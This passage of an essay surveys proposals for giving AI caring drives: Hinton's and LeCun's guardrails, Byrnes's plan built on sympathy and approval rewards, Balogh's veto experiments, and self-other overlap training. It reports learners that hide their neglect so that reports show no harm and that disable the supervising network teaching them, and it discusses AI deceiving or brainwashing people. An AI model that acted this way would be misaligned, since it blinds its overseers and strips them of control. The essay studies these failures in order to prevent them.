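Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of what LeCun himself had been recommending for years. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) had called for systems that can learn, reason and plan, "yet are steerable and safe". Their architecture would let them act only towards objectives that people give them, within certain guardrails. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* names the two guardrails he thinks essential, submission to humans and empathy. He would also add many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives the example of a robot that mustn't swing its arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun regards all of these as the machine's equivalent of instincts.

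The empathy rule is much harder to hard-wire than the knife rule. A camera and fairly ordinary software can detect whether the old man is within reach of the robot's arm, but nothing so simple can detect whether he feels humiliated when the robot cuts up his food. Engineers would have to connect a fixed empathy rule to something the robot has learned about people, which is the symbol grounding problem again. The two essential guardrails can also conflict, for instance if one person orders the robot to frighten another.

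The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that machines lack the chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that human maternal instincts are tied to, according to TechCentral.ie's summary of his criticism. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* includes a response from researchers who agree with him but think the problem goes beyond biochemistry. They argue that nobody can mechanise emotional intelligence, partly because emotions have biological roots and a simulated emotion is strategic.

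Thagard's objection is strong if the aim is a machine that feels what a mother feels, but weaker if the machine only has to act for someone else's good. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, adding one term to the reward was enough to make an agent without hormones feed its partner. The point about strategy is harder to answer, because a machine might show sympathy only to achieve its own goals, and from outside this could look the same as concern.

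The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes what caregiving involves in her column *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*. She writes mainly about parents, grandparents and others who raise children, and she isn't replying to Hinton. She observes that most theories of cooperation describe bargains between independent people. A father caring for a helpless infant doesn't bargain but extends his own interests to include the infant's, which is roughly what the extra term did for Yoshida and Man's agents.

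But Gopnik thinks care also has a purpose that a shared drive doesn't capture, which is to turn a creature that can't make its own decisions into one that can, even if the child ends up rejecting the parent's values. Parents, like teachers and therapists, have to find a difficult balance between guidance and autonomy. An AI that merely found human distress unpleasant would have no reason to seek this balance, and might prefer to keep people safe and dependent. Hinton's comparison also fails here, because babies grow up and take over their own affairs, whereas people might always remain less capable than the AI.

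### Three ingredients for a machine

Byrnes has the most detailed plan for giving a machine social drives. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines researchers who have built a brain-like AI that will lie and cheat for reward, and who ask him what reward function to write instead. He starts from human drives because he thinks a sufficiently humanlike AI can probably bring about a good future if people can, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

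Byrnes would copy only some of the drives. He would include Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leave out the versions that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights. In the simplified formula for Ruth and Tom, engineers would fix friendliness above zero for everybody. Such an AI could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victim. Byrnes doesn't see much use for a separate drive to love humanity, because he thinks love works on much the same engineering principles as Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

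He wants both drives because either one alone would be dangerous. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, since this would make them feel wonderful. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AI take pride in respecting what people want. But an AI that cared only about approval could brainwash people into adoring it.

The first of the plan's three ingredients is a set of concepts for human emotions, labelled so that the reward function can recognise them. Byrnes considers three ways to get these. Engineers could give the AI humanlike emotions and let it learn to recognise them in others, as he thinks people do. They could write the concepts by hand, but he suspects this makes little sense, because most of the work is connecting "sad" to faces, voices and situations, and the AI has to learn those connections. Or they could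 let the AI watch people, perhaps on YouTube, until it forms concepts that predict how people feel, and then find and label those concepts inside it. He tentatively favours the last option.

So Byrnes's favoured version of a built-in drive, like Herd's goal selection, begins with an engineer searching a learned model of people for the right concept. In both approaches, engineers have to tell similar concepts apart. When an actor weeps on screen, for example, "looks sad" applies but "is sad" doesn't, and the engineers need the second concept. If the AI keeps learning, they also face the updating dilemma over whether to let the labels change. Herd would then make the chosen concept the AI's goal, while Byrnes would use it to trigger rewards from which goals develop.

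The second ingredient is attention to people. The AI must use its emotion concepts when it meets or thinks about someone. Byrnes would use detectors for faces and speech, which engineers already know how to build, and slightly reward the AI for paying attention to people. He is inclined to tune these detectors to humans and not to animals. He expects animals to do well enough anyway, because most people want them treated kindly when it requires no sacrifice.

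The last ingredient is a reward triggered by the AI's thoughts about people's feelings. Watching videos could train Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, since nobody in a video is thinking about the AI. To train Approval Reward, the AI would have to talk with real people, who might ask it to solve a problem and say "great!" when it did. The engineers could choose whose approval counts. Byrnes contrasts this with parents, who can't stop their teenagers from coming to admire bad people.

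Leaving nasty emotions such as spite out of an AI might damage its nicer ones. On Byrnes's account, people sense how others feel by using predictors trained on their own feelings, so an AI that had never felt anything like spite might fail to recognise it in someone else. He suggests that engineers may have to include such emotions at very low levels or only during training, or else find a way to detect feelings without having them.

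### Three ways it could fail

Byrnes worries first about whom the AI will treat as a person. It might care as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it spends resources on them that people need. Human detectors for faces and voices reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people disagree about the cases in between. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may change their mind after reading an essay or finding that their friends have started caring about bees. Like Ruth, an AI could also escape the discomfort of sympathy by persuading itself that there is no suffering to worry about.

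Another worry is that people follow norms partly because they might get caught. Byrnes is unusually careful about honesty, and he pictures someone finding out when he feels tempted to say something false. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would discover, so it might never picture being found out. In that case, Approval Reward would work only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another.

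However, Byrnes also argues that some motives can survive a huge difference in power, though only if they develop in the right way. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. Byrnes himself dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly cares if he annoys someone by disagreeing in public. This suggests that pride in being honest drives him more than fear of exposure does.

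Byrnes thinks an AI's built-in drives probably shouldn't start with a desire for approval. Honest and dishonest actions can both please the person whose approval the AI wants, so it will learn to aim for making that person look pleased. He would rather start with a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding things. He believes that in people like him, these grow into pride in working out the truth and telling others. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" and would want this kind of AI as an adviser. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every other plan he can think of seems worse.

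His third worry is that desires about outcomes will slowly crowd out other desires. An AI that wants everyone to feel bliss but also wants to respect social norms could shift the norms year by year until they permit the drips. Byrnes again hopes that the AI's pride would make it object. He also points out that infinitely strong sympathy would override every other motive and infinitely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should work, though he admits that this is little help to an engineer who doesn't know the right strength.

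### A learner that fetches water

Csaba Balogh, of Semmelweis University in Budapest, explored Hinton's proposal in November 2026 using a model world small enough to check completely. People in it sometimes become thirsty and ask for water, and a learner has two steps to bring it. The learner can also earn a reward by working on its own task, while a thirsty person's thanks are worth a reward of 3. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the learner has to spend a step replacing it. Missing a deadline counts as a lapse, which is less serious than a poisoning.

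Balogh's first result concerns a learner that tries only to maximise its own reward:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the learner's rewards at each step, and γ = 0.95 makes later rewards count for less. J doesn't include the labels that mark some outcomes as harmful. If learning depends only on J and the starting settings, reversing every label can't change the policy the learner develops. When Balogh reversed them in a computer experiment, the policy developed identically. In a later test, a learner without any measure of harm could see who was thirsty and still let about 0.35 requests lapse per step.

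The theorem is close to true by definition, and its proof takes one line. Balogh warns that it doesn't show that concern can't arise from richer training, or that a language model's knowledge of care has no effect. It also doesn't favour drives over learned models. It rules out neither, because a sympathy drive and a goal built on a preference model both refer to what happens to people.

Including people in the objective may still not be enough. Suppose causing harm costs the learner c, and its own task pays r. In a single choice, it will do harm whenever:

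r − c > 3

With a penalty of 1,000, the agent neglects a thirsty person once its own task is worth more than 1,003. This is a simple version of Byrnes's third worry, since a drive that works as one reward among others can be outweighed by a larger one. Engineers can set a high enough penalty to be safe if they know the maximum value of any action, but nobody knows that maximum for a powerful AI that keeps finding new goals.

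Balogh therefore uses a veto. People decide in advance what counts as harm, and a supervising network, which Balogh calls the mother, trains the learner to score actions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for actions that would lead to less harm. If any action scores at least 0.5, the learner may choose only among those that do. If none does, it must take one with the highest score. The learner's own reward decides only between the remaining actions, so even a very large reward can't make it choose an excluded one. This also mixes the two approaches, because the list of harms is built in while the judgement of which actions cause them is learned.

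The score has to include the later harm an action leads to, not just immediate harm. If the water is poisoned and the learner spends one of its two remaining steps on its own task, nobody is harmed yet, but it can then only hand over poison or miss the deadline. An earlier version that learned only from immediate harm made this mistake in one of five runs of Balogh's preregistered test. The test as a whole did not pass, partly because some of its criteria required less harm than was achievable in that world.

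### Keeping the judgement while learning

The most interesting trial concerns what happens to a fixed goal when the learner's internal representations keep changing. Balogh added a second small world, in which the learner prepares a reply before saying it aloud and one word is harmful. Balogh then trained the network further to push its internal representations of a harmless word and the harmful word towards each other. Before each training step was accepted, a rule checked whether the network could still tell every acceptable action from every unacceptable one by a fixed margin. If it couldn't, the rule shortened or rejected the step.

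Without the rule, two of the three networks forbade every possible action in some situations, and the third allowed harmful speech. With it, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, with each network tested from 162 starting situations. In 54 of these episodes, harm was already unavoidable, and the networks chose the least harmful option.

Balogh also compared the learned veto with other ways of choosing, over the same 162 situations:

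| How the learner chooses | Episodes with avoidable harm | Average reward for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 144 | 68.67 |
| Veto on immediate harm only | 18 | 35.52 |
| Exact veto that looks ahead | 0 | 22.73 |
| Learned veto, protected during training | 0 | 22.73 |

The learned veto matched the exact one, but care reduced the learner's own reward by about two thirds. The protection also slows learning. In one run, the rule rejected 72 of the 120 proposed steps outright. A developer whose competitors learn faster might be tempted to switch the rule off.

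These guarantees depend on people describing everything that matters beforehand. The two worlds needed only 27 and 21 kinds of judgement. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the old judgements permitted actions that were no longer safe, because they could not represent the second person. The robot in the garden would face situations nobody had described every day. The rule that protects correct judgements also preserves wrong ones.

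The experiments also bear on Byrnes's worry about who counts. In early trials, a learner trained with people called Anna and Béla failed to treat a newcomer, Cili, properly in a quarter to a third of cases. Balogh solved this by building the network to process everyone the same way, whatever their name. This fix works when engineers can specify who is a person, but it doesn't help a machine decide whether a bee or a teddy bear is one.

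The learner also has to be able to see the harm it causes. In another trial, Balogh gave learners a new action, "hide", that concealed their neglect. One learner judged harm from reports of what had happened. It hid at virtually every step and caused 22 times the unavoidable amount of harm, while the reports showed none. Another judged harm from the thirsty person's actual state and treated hiding as a lapse from the first example onward, so it caused only the unavoidable harm. A powerful AI might fake the person's state as well, and Balogh accepts that the method would then fail.

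Hinton's claim that a caring system would choose to stay that way remains open. Balogh's guarantees assume that the learner can't tamper with the veto or the update rule, and no result shows whether it would leave them alone if it could. In one discouraging trial, the learner could disable the mother network during its upbringing, and doing so became worthwhile at certain moments once the thanks for helping were worth less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. With thanks worth 3, a reward of about 3.7 for its own task was enough. The trial shows that a learner can respect a ban on harming one group while getting rid of whoever teaches it the ban, though this isn't the same as removing its own care.

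### Empathy inside a language model

Researchers have also tried to give existing language models something like empathy. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained models to have more similar internal activity when processing a sentence about themselves and a matching sentence about someone else. The idea comes from research on human empathy, which found that people's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own pain and to another person's.

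The test for deception was a story in which a burglar called Bob wants to steal the more valuable of two objects and asks the model which room to look in. Mistral-7B, a small model, misled Bob 73.6% of the time before the training and 17.2% afterwards. Two larger models, with 27 and 78 billion parameters, misled him every time before the training, and 9.3% and 2.7% of the time afterwards. The training did little damage to the models' other abilities.

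These are large effects from a simple method, but it isn't clear that they have much to do with care. Many kind people would lie to a burglar to protect the owner of the valuables. A model that sends Bob to the right room may have become more honest, or worse at keeping Bob's wishes apart from its own. If overlap makes a model treat other people's wants as its own, engineers still have to decide whose wants it should adopt when people disagree. The old man's robot also needs to detect that he is cold even when it isn't cold itself.

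A model might also inherit a disposition from another model without anyone intending it. Balogh cites work by Cloud and colleagues, who fine-tuned one language model on the outputs of another. The first model could pick up a trait of the second even when the outputs were only sequences of numbers. In their experiments, this happened only when the two models shared the same base or closely matched in behaviour. This is both hopeful and alarming for Hinton's proposal, because an AI might pass on either care or malice to its successors.

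### What the same drives do in people

People are the main evidence that social drives can work, but their record is mixed. In Byrnes's theory, the circuit behind sympathy also produces spite. Social drives did not stop people from keeping slaves. Even the rats that freed their companions mostly left strangers trapped.

Maternal care is an especially partial drive. A mother who would die for her own child may give little thought to a neighbor's child, and may disadvantage that child to get hers a place at a good school. Gopnik notes that care is usually rooted in particular relationships, and that many religious traditions ask people to extend the care they give their families to everyone. They wouldn't need to ask if the instinct did this on its own. An AI mother devoted to its own user, or to the company that built it, could be dangerous to everyone else.

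Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can leave drives out and adjust the strength of those they keep. Byrnes wants to find out which drives to copy, and at what strength, by studying why people's personalities differ. He believes genes explain a large part of why some people are scrupulously honest and respect what others want, while some flatter or bully. If he could trace these traits to stronger or weaker innate drives, engineers might know how to build an AI that resembles the honest, respectful people.

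Even a perfect copy of the kindest person's social drives would be untested in an AI with the kind of power Byrnes expects, because no human has ever had that kind of power over everyone else. Byrnes's imagined pessimist points out that people often go wrong when nobody can check them. His optimist answers with Lee Kuan Yew, who held a great deal of power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee governed one small country among many, and other people could still oppose him.
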